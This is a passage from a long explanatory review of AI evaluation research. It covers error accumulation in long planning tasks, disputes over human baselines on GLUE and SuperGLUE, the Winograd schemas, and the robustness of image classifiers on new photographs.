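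Gemini still wrote far more reasoning on the disguised problems, so familiar words still help. Conventional planners also use much less computation, typically solving a problem within seconds on one ordinary processor. But the claim that language models can't plan, which was accurate for the models of 2022 and 2023, is now out of date.

### How small errors add up

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect models to fail on long problems. They tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two that are next to each other. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

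They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training included the working. The new problems it got right required chains of steps that had appeared more often in its training data than those required by the problems it got wrong. For one kind of multiplication, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained a mistake, a sign that the model had partly memorized the answers.

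The mathematical argument assumes that each step has an independent chance ε of a mistake and that one mistake is enough to ruin the answer. The chance of getting all n steps right is then (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The Tower of Hanoi, for example, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023. A model that is 99.9% accurate on each move has about a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of finishing without an error. With 20 disks, which need 1,048,575 moves, it has practically no chance.

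This changes if the model can recover. Suppose that after going wrong it gets back on track with probability c at each step. If s is the chance of being right after a given number of steps, then:

s after n steps = (1 − ε − c) × (s after n − 1 steps) + c

Over many steps, s approaches c / (c + ε). With ε = 0.001 and no recovery (c = 0), the limit is zero. If c is 0.01, the limit is about 91%. Dziri and colleagues include c in their proof but assume it is far smaller than ε, because they consider only recovery by luck. A model that checks its work can recover from errors much more often than it would by luck.

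Checking each move can also catch mistakes before they enter the solution. If a checker catches 90% of wrong moves, never rejects a right one, and has the model retry the moves it rejects, the error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The chance of a flawless 10-disk run then rises from 36% to 90%.

Another method is to ask for each move several times and take the majority answer. The table shows the chance of a flawless run if each attempt is 99.9% accurate and the mistakes are independent.

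| Disks | Moves | One attempt per move | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost 0 | 4% | 99% |

Real mistakes aren't fully independent, since a confusing position may mislead every attempt. Still, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect solution to the 20-disk puzzle with a similar method. Each model call handled a single move, and the system collected votes until one answer was far enough ahead, throwing out responses that showed signs of trouble. Much of the success came from the harness, the software around the model that divided up the task and counted the votes.

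The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to systems that rarely catch their own mistakes. It is also not specific to language models, since Dziri and colleagues note that their proofs cover any solver that is good but imperfect at each step, which would include a person working by hand.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Several Apple researchers who had worked on GSM-Symbolic tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). They used four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a checkers puzzle and a river crossing. A simulator checked every move. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 beat ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones both kinds scored zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at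 seven or eight disks.

Two findings suggested that the models' failure came from more than a shortage of computing. Near the point of collapse, they wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help, even though they then only had to follow it.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. It blamed the experiment's design and raised three main objections.

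One objection was that the models ran out of room to answer. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a solution with 12 disks but not 13. Some models had also written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues answered that on eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that only stopped early would not have made an illegal move first, so the length limit doesn't explain the main result.

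Lawsen was right about the river crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross without certain combinations ever being left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, but the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. A revised version of the Apple paper leaves out these unsolvable cases, as well as Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The revision notes that the models mostly failed with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

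Lawsen's remaining objection was that the models could have written a program. Several models nearly always succeeded when asked for one that prints the 15-disk solution, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The Apple researchers replied that the program is so well known that a model could have memorized it. They compared using it to a student using software on an exam about solving integrals by hand. Their reply is fair if the question is whether a model can carry out a long procedure by itself, but it matters much less to someone who just wants the puzzle solved.

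Compounding errors seem to explain part of the collapse, but a fixed error rate per move doesn't fit the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. If its accuracy there was 98%, a fixed error rate would predict about 85% on eight disks, where the models were already starting to fail. Claude also made its first mistake earlier on 12 disks than on 10. Mistakes must have become more likely on the larger puzzles.

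*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the Hanoi test with shuffled disk labels, so a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed again, but the scores matched a formula for how small random errors accumulate. The same was true of Dziri and colleagues' list problem, even when the prompt included the method. The paper takes these matches as evidence that the models' reasoning had not failed.

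*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, also reports a sharp collapse in performance on long Hanoi puzzles. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models solved about 1% of problems with very long chains of steps on their own, but 88% when they could write and run programs.

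### Did the drops reveal a lasting limit?

At least one current model no longer fails on small planning problems. Disguising the names in a problem once caused total failure, but it reduced the performance of the strongest model that Corrêa and colleagues tested by only a few percent. The performance gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared by 2024, except on harder versions. Models still have difficulty carrying out a very long procedure exactly without tools or outside checks.

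In 2024, o1 was still less accurate when the correct answer was an unlikely one, and irrelevant facts still misled o1-preview. These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether either weakness has lasted. It is also unclear whether models still struggle with the base-9 test, but GPT-4 improved after seeing a few examples, so a permanent barrier there is unlikely.

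Critics drew both modest and sweeping conclusions from these experiments. Wu and colleagues concluded, correctly, only that the models of 2023 relied partly on familiar conditions. Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and claimed that the models of 2024 could not reason logically, which their data could not establish. The strongest conclusion, that language models would always depend on familiar wording and could not solve new multi-step problems, has proved wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 new planning problems with every meaningful name removed, and GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps without running any code.

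Evidence so far supports the narrower claim that accuracy falls sharply when a model has to carry out enough steps unaided. The number of steps at which this happens has grown, and it depends on how reliably a system detects its own mistakes.

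## Comparisons with human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE

In June 2019, a Microsoft system scored higher than people on GLUE, a popular set of English language tests. By January 2021, another had done the same on SuperGLUE, which was designed to be harder. Both benchmarks average scores from several tasks into one, so these results depend on the averaging method and on how researchers measured human performance.

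### Nine tasks and one score

For *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) collected nine tasks from existing datasets, some of which contain artifacts that baselines given only part of the input can exploit. Four tasks are versions of natural language inference. In three others, a system judges how close two sentences or questions are in meaning. In one of the last two, it decides whether a movie review is positive, and in the other, whether a sentence is grammatical.

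Some tasks have two measures, such as accuracy and F1, which GLUE averages into one task score. The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, so a task with 146 test questions counts as much as one with 391,000.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GLUE | Early baseline (ELMo) | 66.5 | not yet measured |
| 2018 | GLUE | OpenAI's GPT | 72.8 | not yet measured |
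| 2018 | GLUE | BERT | 80.2 | not yet measured |
| May 24, 2019 | GLUE | Microsoft's variant of BERT | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| June 6, 2019 | GLUE | Improved Microsoft system | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | GLUE | XLNet | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| May 2019 | SuperGLUE | BERT with extra training | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| December 29, 2020 | SuperGLUE | DeBERTa | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| January 6, 2021 | SuperGLUE | Several DeBERTa models combined | 90.3 | 89.8 |

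*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported the first overall human score on GLUE. The best system at the time was 3.2 points below it. A Microsoft system passed the human score 13 days later.

By then, Bowman and others were already replacing the benchmark. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) explain in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE had almost no room left to show improvement, although systems still had obvious weaknesses. On sentence pairs that experts had written to diagnose errors, the best systems scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80, while guessing would score about zero.

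SuperGLUE's creators asked others in the field for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They tested the suitable ones on BERT and people, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. This selection guaranteed a wide initial gap between BERT and human scores. They expected the gap to be hard to close, but DeBERTa closed it in under 20 months, as measured by average score.

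### Twenty examples and a majority vote

Nangia and Bowman hired non-expert online workers. For each task, a worker read short instructions and practiced on 20 examples, with the answers available. Workers who got less than 65% right could not continue. The researchers then collected five workers' answers to each of up to 500 random test questions per task, and usually counted the most common answer as the human answer. Pay averaged $17 an hour, and $7.60 during practice.

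Nangia and Bowman called their result a conservative estimate of human performance. On a task that asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT beat the workers by 12.6 F1 points, but it had trained on 364,000 labeled examples and the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman could not work out simple instructions that matched the dataset's labels. When they trained BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its overall score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

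On questions where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT scored 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. That comparison favors people, since it leaves out the questions they find confusing.

Majority voting also raises the human score. If five workers each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The GLUE baseline therefore measures the combined answers of workers with very little training, which may be more or less accurate than those of one well-prepared person.

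### Ahead on average, behind on five tasks

*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the first single model to pass the human average on SuperGLUE. The table gives the model's score on each task, averaging the two measures where a task has two.

| Task | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB: inference about what a speaker believes | 97.35 | 96.05 | −1.3 |
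| COPA: choosing a likely cause or effect | 100.0 | 96.8 | −3.2 |
| MultiRC: questions that draw on several sentences | 66.85 | 75.95 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD: filling in a missing name in a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE: inference from news and Wikipedia | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 76.4 | −3.6 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
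| Average | 89.8 | 89.9 | +0.1 |

DeBERTa scored lower than people on five of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Its three leads total 13.3 points and its five deficits total 12.6, so its average across the eight tasks was about 0.1 points higher than theirs. Without MultiRC, people would have had the higher average, 93.1 to 91.9. In July 2019, the top system on GLUE had also beaten people on average but on only four of the nine tasks.

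Some of the human scores are also uncertain. The perfect scores on COPA and WSC come from samples of 100 questions each. A group only as accurate as DeBERTa on COPA would get all 100 right about 4% of the time. People were probably better than DeBERTa at COPA, but the true difference may be smaller than 3.2 points.

### What "superhuman" meant

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues found that the best systems had passed the human score on six of eight popular language benchmarks, but argued that the comparisons were unfair to people.

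Some of the answers in the answer keys were wrong. One SuperGLUE passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key says it is bad to wash your hair with it. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" wrong. A careful reader loses points on such questions, but a system can learn a dataset's quirks from its training examples.

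People and systems also took different tests. On BoolQ, the human score covers about 3% of the questions that the systems answered. The instructions given to human participants were sometimes not published, and pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's makers measured themselves. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the weak human scores, which is plausible, but they did not repeat the tests with better-paid people.

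In 2023, people still led the top five systems on COPA, WiC, WSC and the diagnostic sentence pairs, by less than four points on each. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman ability. They also admitted that, without a fairer comparison, nobody could claim that people were still better.

### The Winograd schemas

WSC, the pronoun task, began as a test of common sense. Computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A system sees one version of each pair, chosen at random, so a system that relies only on the unchanged words will be right only half the time. Levesque also ruled out pairs that could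 be solved by simple word associations, such as the link between "racecar" and "fast".

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reviews AI systems' progress on pronoun problems. The best of six systems in a 2016 contest scored 58%. In 2018, systems based on BERT scored no higher on GLUE's version than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on a standard set of 273 questions then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Most human groups had scored between 90% and 96% on such problems. The successful systems combined pretraining on large amounts of text with further training on pronoun problems.

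Progress on this one small task had a large effect on GLUE averages. Microsoft's system scored 65.1 on it in May 2019, and by June the best score was 89.0. A gain that large adds 2.7 points to a GLUE average, most of the 3.2 points by which the best system had trailed people.

Cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted such an outcome in a 2011 email to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the questions. He warned that engineers would look for "clever tricks" to solve this narrow problem without solving understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Gary Marcus, say he was right. They note that word associations can solve 37 of the 273 questions. In one, either a tree or a roof needs to be "repaired", and people usually repair roofs.

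They concluded that using a task as a stand-in for common sense requires a solid argument connecting the two. People may use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, but a machine may do it another way. The questions also covered too little of everyday life, and their easily scored format did not require a system to explain its answers.

The test's advocates rejected it only after machines passed it, which may look suspicious. Their conclusion is more credible because Hofstadter and four other researchers had raised similar concerns before any system did well. But that conclusion is only about the test, and the systems' success did not show whether they had common sense.

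### Removing the clues by machine

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to build a larger version without the clues. Online workers wrote pairs of sentences, and other workers checked them. The researchers then used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If at least 75% of the classifiers that had not trained on a question got it right, the question was probably too easy. The researchers discarded up to 500 of the easiest questions, then repeated the process until few easy ones remained.

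The filter caught patterns that people might miss. In one question, for example, the climber who could manage only beginner walls was the "weak" one, so a system could answer by matching a negative description to a negative word. On the remaining 12,282 questions, the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94%.

Another system, UNICORN, later reached 91.2%. Kocijan and colleagues also found that the filter had often removed only one question from a pair, leaving 56% of the remaining questions without the twin that served as a safeguard in Levesque's design. Some questions contained their own answers, such as one that mentions "square tablecloths" and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

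None of the general-purpose models with scores listed in *WinoWhat* (2025) reached the human level. GPT-4 got 87.5% after seeing a few examples, and Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, got 83.7%. Some of the questions are faulty, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap reflects a lack of common sense.

### Proposed repairs

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, gave two more reasons not to build tests from one model's mistakes. This can remove whole skills that the model already has, and a new model can top the ranking by making different mistakes instead of fewer. They wanted to repair ordinary benchmarks, and proposed four criteria:

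- A higher score should mean that a system is better at the task. Experts could fill gaps in tests written by online workers, or designers could pay workers extra for avoiding overused words.
- The labels should be reliable. Designers can collect more opinions on each question, then drop the disputed ones or accept several answers.
- The test should be large enough to detect small improvements. Telling 98.1% from 98% takes about 100 times as many questions as telling 81% from 80%. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.
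- The test should not reward harmful social biases. Separate bias tests should accompany the main score.

Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four of their criteria. Researchers since then seem to have followed only part of their advice. SuperGLUE already required a test of gender bias, but Bowman and Dahl found that most papers didn't report the result. Two years later, Declerck and colleagues were still asking for better training and pay for the people who label questions. MMStar, a 2024 image benchmark, combined the hand checks Bowman and Dahl wanted with the model filtering they opposed.

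### Was the label earned?

Skeptics were right that systems had not earned the "superhuman" label in 2019 to 2021. The systems had passed a published human average, but people were still better at many of the tasks it covered. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, warned at the time that passing the SuperGLUE average did not mean passing people on every task. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that DeBERTa's makers thought it was "by no means" at the human level.

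The claim that human-level understanding was still far away is now partly out of date. Pengcheng He and colleagues made it because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration, by combining what they learned from other tasks, while DeBERTa needed training examples for each SuperGLUE task. Current chatbots routinely carry out new tasks from written instructions. They also give free-form answers about long documents, which Kocijan and colleagues had suggested as a better test than pronouns. Whether they understand language as well as people do remains open. Nobody said how many years "far away" meant, and the human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE are too unreliable to decide the question.

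## New photographs for image classifiers

Image classifiers beat a human score on ImageNet in 2015, four years before language systems did so on GLUE. Researchers tested these classifiers on new photographs to find out whether they could recognize objects in general, or only in the kind of photograph they had trained on. Some teams kept the distribution shift, the difference between a model's training data and its test data, as small as they could, and others made it large on purpose.

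### Cows on grass and cats with elephant skin

A classifier may recognize cows in ordinary photographs but miss a cow on a beach. Most cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so it learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many such failures have the same cause, which it calls shortcut learning. Networks have labeled empty green hills as a herd of grazing sheep. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

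An ordinary test set can't reveal such a shortcut, because it comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same patterns. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes switched places. The researchers also argue that adding data rarely removes shortcuts.

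An earlier experiment tested whether networks recognize objects by their shape, as people mostly do, or by their texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used software to give one picture the texture of another, producing images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. The table covers only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

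| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Networks did not need to learn much about shapes to do well on ImageNet. A network that used only patches nine pixels wide still had the right label among its five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. It resembles the classifiers that did well on language inference without seeing the premise.

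The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The network's design was the same, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Recht and colleagues made the shift as small as possible. They built their new test, ImageNetV2, by searching the photo site Flickr for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using only pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Online workers saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

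The workers also judged some of the original photographs, so the researchers could choose ten new photographs per category with about the same mix of selection frequencies as the old ones. The researchers also reviewed the labels by hand. The finished set had 10,000 photographs, which is enough to rule out chance as the cause of a drop of 11 to 14 points.

On the new photographs, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When models were allowed five guesses per photograph, the accuracy of the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, between the best contest results of 2013 and 2014.

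The later models, which came from the most tuning, lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than the earlier ones. This counted against the suspicion of overfitting, that years of tuning on the same test had adapted the models to its photographs. Across the models, accuracy on the new photographs was about 1.11 × (accuracy on the old ones) − 20.2. The ranking changed little: the top model came third, the fourth came first, and AlexNet stayed 64th. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount.

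The choice of photographs also had a large effect on scores. On a version made from the pictures workers selected most often, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test, but on the matched version they scored 11.8 points lower. The researchers had checked the labels in both versions, so this difference of about 14 points came from how easy the pictures were.

### Were the new photographs harder?

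Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching and explained it with coins. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in 1,000. These have the same record as the trick coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

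Ten workers judged each photograph, so its selection frequency depended partly on chance. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality check, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr. A high selection frequency was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a new candidate than for an ImageNet photograph with the same score.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, although Recht and colleagues had measured the new ones as slightly higher. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that the flawed matching caused 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, unexplained.

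This correction is convincing, partly because it explains why the gap grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five workers' judgments per picture, which made luck more important. But the harder photographs seem to have reduced the models' accuracy more than people's. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

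### Better labels for the old photographs

Some of ImageNet's labels were also a problem. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but ImageNet accepts only one label. It also has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabeled the original test photographs. They used models to generate candidate labels, and five people judged the candidates for the 24,889 of 50,000 photographs where the models did not all agree with the old label. A model's answer then counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

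Each point gained on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. This is apparently because the stronger models had learned which object in a photograph the original labelers tended to name. For example, most photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

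This seems to conflict with the finding that gains carried over fully to ImageNetV2. But Recht and colleagues had copied the original labeling procedure, including having labelers judge one category at a time, so a model that had learned the quirks of that procedure could benefit on both tests. Beyer and colleagues also included stronger models than Recht and colleagues had.

The claim that progress on ImageNet was only overfitting has failed. Better models also did better on new photographs, and even the strongest models' gains partly carried over to the new labels. The narrower claim that some of the later gains came from learning the quirks of ImageNet's labels has held up.

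### Chairs from unusual angles

People usually upload photographs of chairs standing upright in ordinary places. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, removed such regularities by having workers photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly chose which of four rooms each worker should use, how to turn the object, and whether to take the picture from above, from the side or at an angle, so a worker might have to photograph an overturned chair in a bathroom. The workers received only a description of the object, because an example picture might have influenced which object they chose.

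The resulting test has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those shared categories, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 did 40% to 45% worse than on ImageNet. Newer models did better than older ones, but the gap stayed large.

ObjectNet is easier than ImageNet in some ways, since most objects are in the center of the picture with nothing hiding them, but a few of the views are hard for people too. Taori and colleagues note that another researcher found possible labeling errors, but that a substantial drop remained after allowing for them. Scores did drop on new photographs, as skeptics claimed, though the size of the drop depends heavily on how people collect the photographs.

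### Measuring robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on the old photographs predicted accuracy on new ones very well. When they plotted one against the other on suitably scaled axes, the models fell close to a line. A better score on new photographs therefore doesn't show that a model has been made more robust, because the model may only be better in general.

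They therefore define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy one would expect from its score on the old ones:

ρ = (accuracy on new photographs) − β(accuracy on old photographs)

Here β is the line for ordinary models, and the formula from Recht and colleagues can serve as a rough version of it for ImageNetV2. For a hypothetical model that scores 80% on ImageNet, the formula gives a predicted score of 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new photographs. If the model scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. The table compares it with three other hypothetical models.

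| Invented model | Old photographs | New photographs | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary but more accurate | 85 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 0 |
| Robust | 80 | 72.0 | 68.6 | +3.4 |
| Robust but less accurate | 70 | 62.0 | 57.5 | +4.5 |

The last model has the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on both sets, so few people would want to use it. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a change to a model raises its accuracy on the new photographs at all.

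By these measures, most techniques for making models robust did little. Many had been designed for artificial changes such as added noise or blur, and success on those rarely carried over to new photographs. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced a drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 million images gained no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would "likely require new algorithmic ideas" and a better understanding of how training data affects robustness.

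They also tested models on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. This rapid improvement supports Bowman's objection that tests made from one model's mistakes reveal little about later models.

### Why the scores form a line

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way such a line could arise. They assign each model a skill s and each set of photographs a difficulty μ. If all photographs in a set are equally hard, a model's accuracy on that set is Φ(s − μ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

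On photographs with a difficulty of 0, models with skills of 1 and 0.2 score 84% and 58%. If the difficulty rises to 0.35, they score 74% and 44%. The ranking stays the same, but the stronger model loses about 10 points and the weaker one about 14. This difference comes only from the shape of the curve. Recht and colleagues offer their model of skill and difficulty as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

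In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines outside ImageNet, for satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line but not above it.

Models that scored better on familiar data did not always score better on new data. In a test of detecting cancer in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on new data.

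ImageNet gains also did not reliably carry over to practical uses. In 2023 Alex Fang and two colleagues adapted ImageNet models to six datasets collected for real tasks, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On several of these, models with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently do better.

### What CLIP changed

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with a list of category names and chooses the best match. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labeled photographs, an ability researchers call zero-shot classification.

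*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compared CLIP with the best earlier models, including Google's Noisy Student. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Noisy Student | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP fitted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
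| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 47.6 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Paintings, sculptures and similar | 74.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP scored 12 points lower than Noisy Student on ImageNet but higher on the last three tests. Its accuracy gap between old and new pictures was up to 75% smaller than that of ordinary ImageNet models. About two points of its lead on ObjectNet came from using that test's own category names.

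Most of CLIP's advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to its output using ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on seven sets of new pictures fell slightly. By the rough formula above, CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 fell from 5.7 points to 1.3.

CLIP was trained on a much wider range of pictures than ImageNet contains, which is a likelier explanation for its robustness than its learning from text, which is richer than a single label. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang et al., 2022) tested the text explanation by training models on ImageNet photographs with captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, and neither kind was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

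Skeptics can object that the "new" photographs were not very new to CLIP, because its training data may have included copies of them. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for copies of test pictures. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had no overlap, because its photographs became public after the researchers had collected CLIP's training data. Copied test pictures therefore explain very little of the result.

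It is harder to dismiss the possibility that CLIP did well because its training data contained similar kinds of pictures. Radford and colleagues attribute its success with paintings and sculptures partly to the large amount of creative work in that data. On the simple task of recognizing handwritten digits, CLIP scored 88%, worse than a basic classifier that used only the raw pixels, and they found almost no similar pictures in the training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalization and instead relies on training data so varied that almost any test will resemble it. On Chollet's view, its developers had achieved much of its skill by supplying data.

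Effective robustness also depends partly on which photographs the researcher treats as the familiar baseline. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models are clearly more robust when that baseline is ImageNet. But it cites a study that used a different collection of web photographs as the baseline and found no model significantly more robust than the others.

### Does the gap persist?

In 2020, Taori and colleagues had good reason to doubt that more data would be enough, since a thousandfold increase had barely helped. Within a year, CLIP had closed much of the gap, and varied data seems to have been the main reason. Taori and colleagues had expected progress to need new algorithms, which now looks mostly wrong. The broader claim by Geirhos and colleagues, that more data rarely removes shortcuts, has held up better. CLIP's trouble with handwritten digits shows that a model trained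 on hundreds of millions of pictures can still fail on an unfamiliar kind.

The same questions now arise for vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture in ordinary text. Researchers are still building tests for them, including *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which measures their robustness, and *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which ranks them by the cues they rely on. Some of these models still use shortcuts, similar to the problem with cows and grass. In 2026 experiments by Lan and colleagues, small open models often named the original object even after the researchers had replaced it with another. The experiments don't show how the leading models would do.

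It is unclear whether the gap will persist. It has shrunk greatly on the tests that critics used in 2019, but even zero-shot CLIP lost six points on ImageNetV2. The question is harder to test for the leading models of 2026 because their developers rarely publish the training data, so outsiders can't easily tell which kinds of photograph are new to a model.

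## New and unsolved questions for language models

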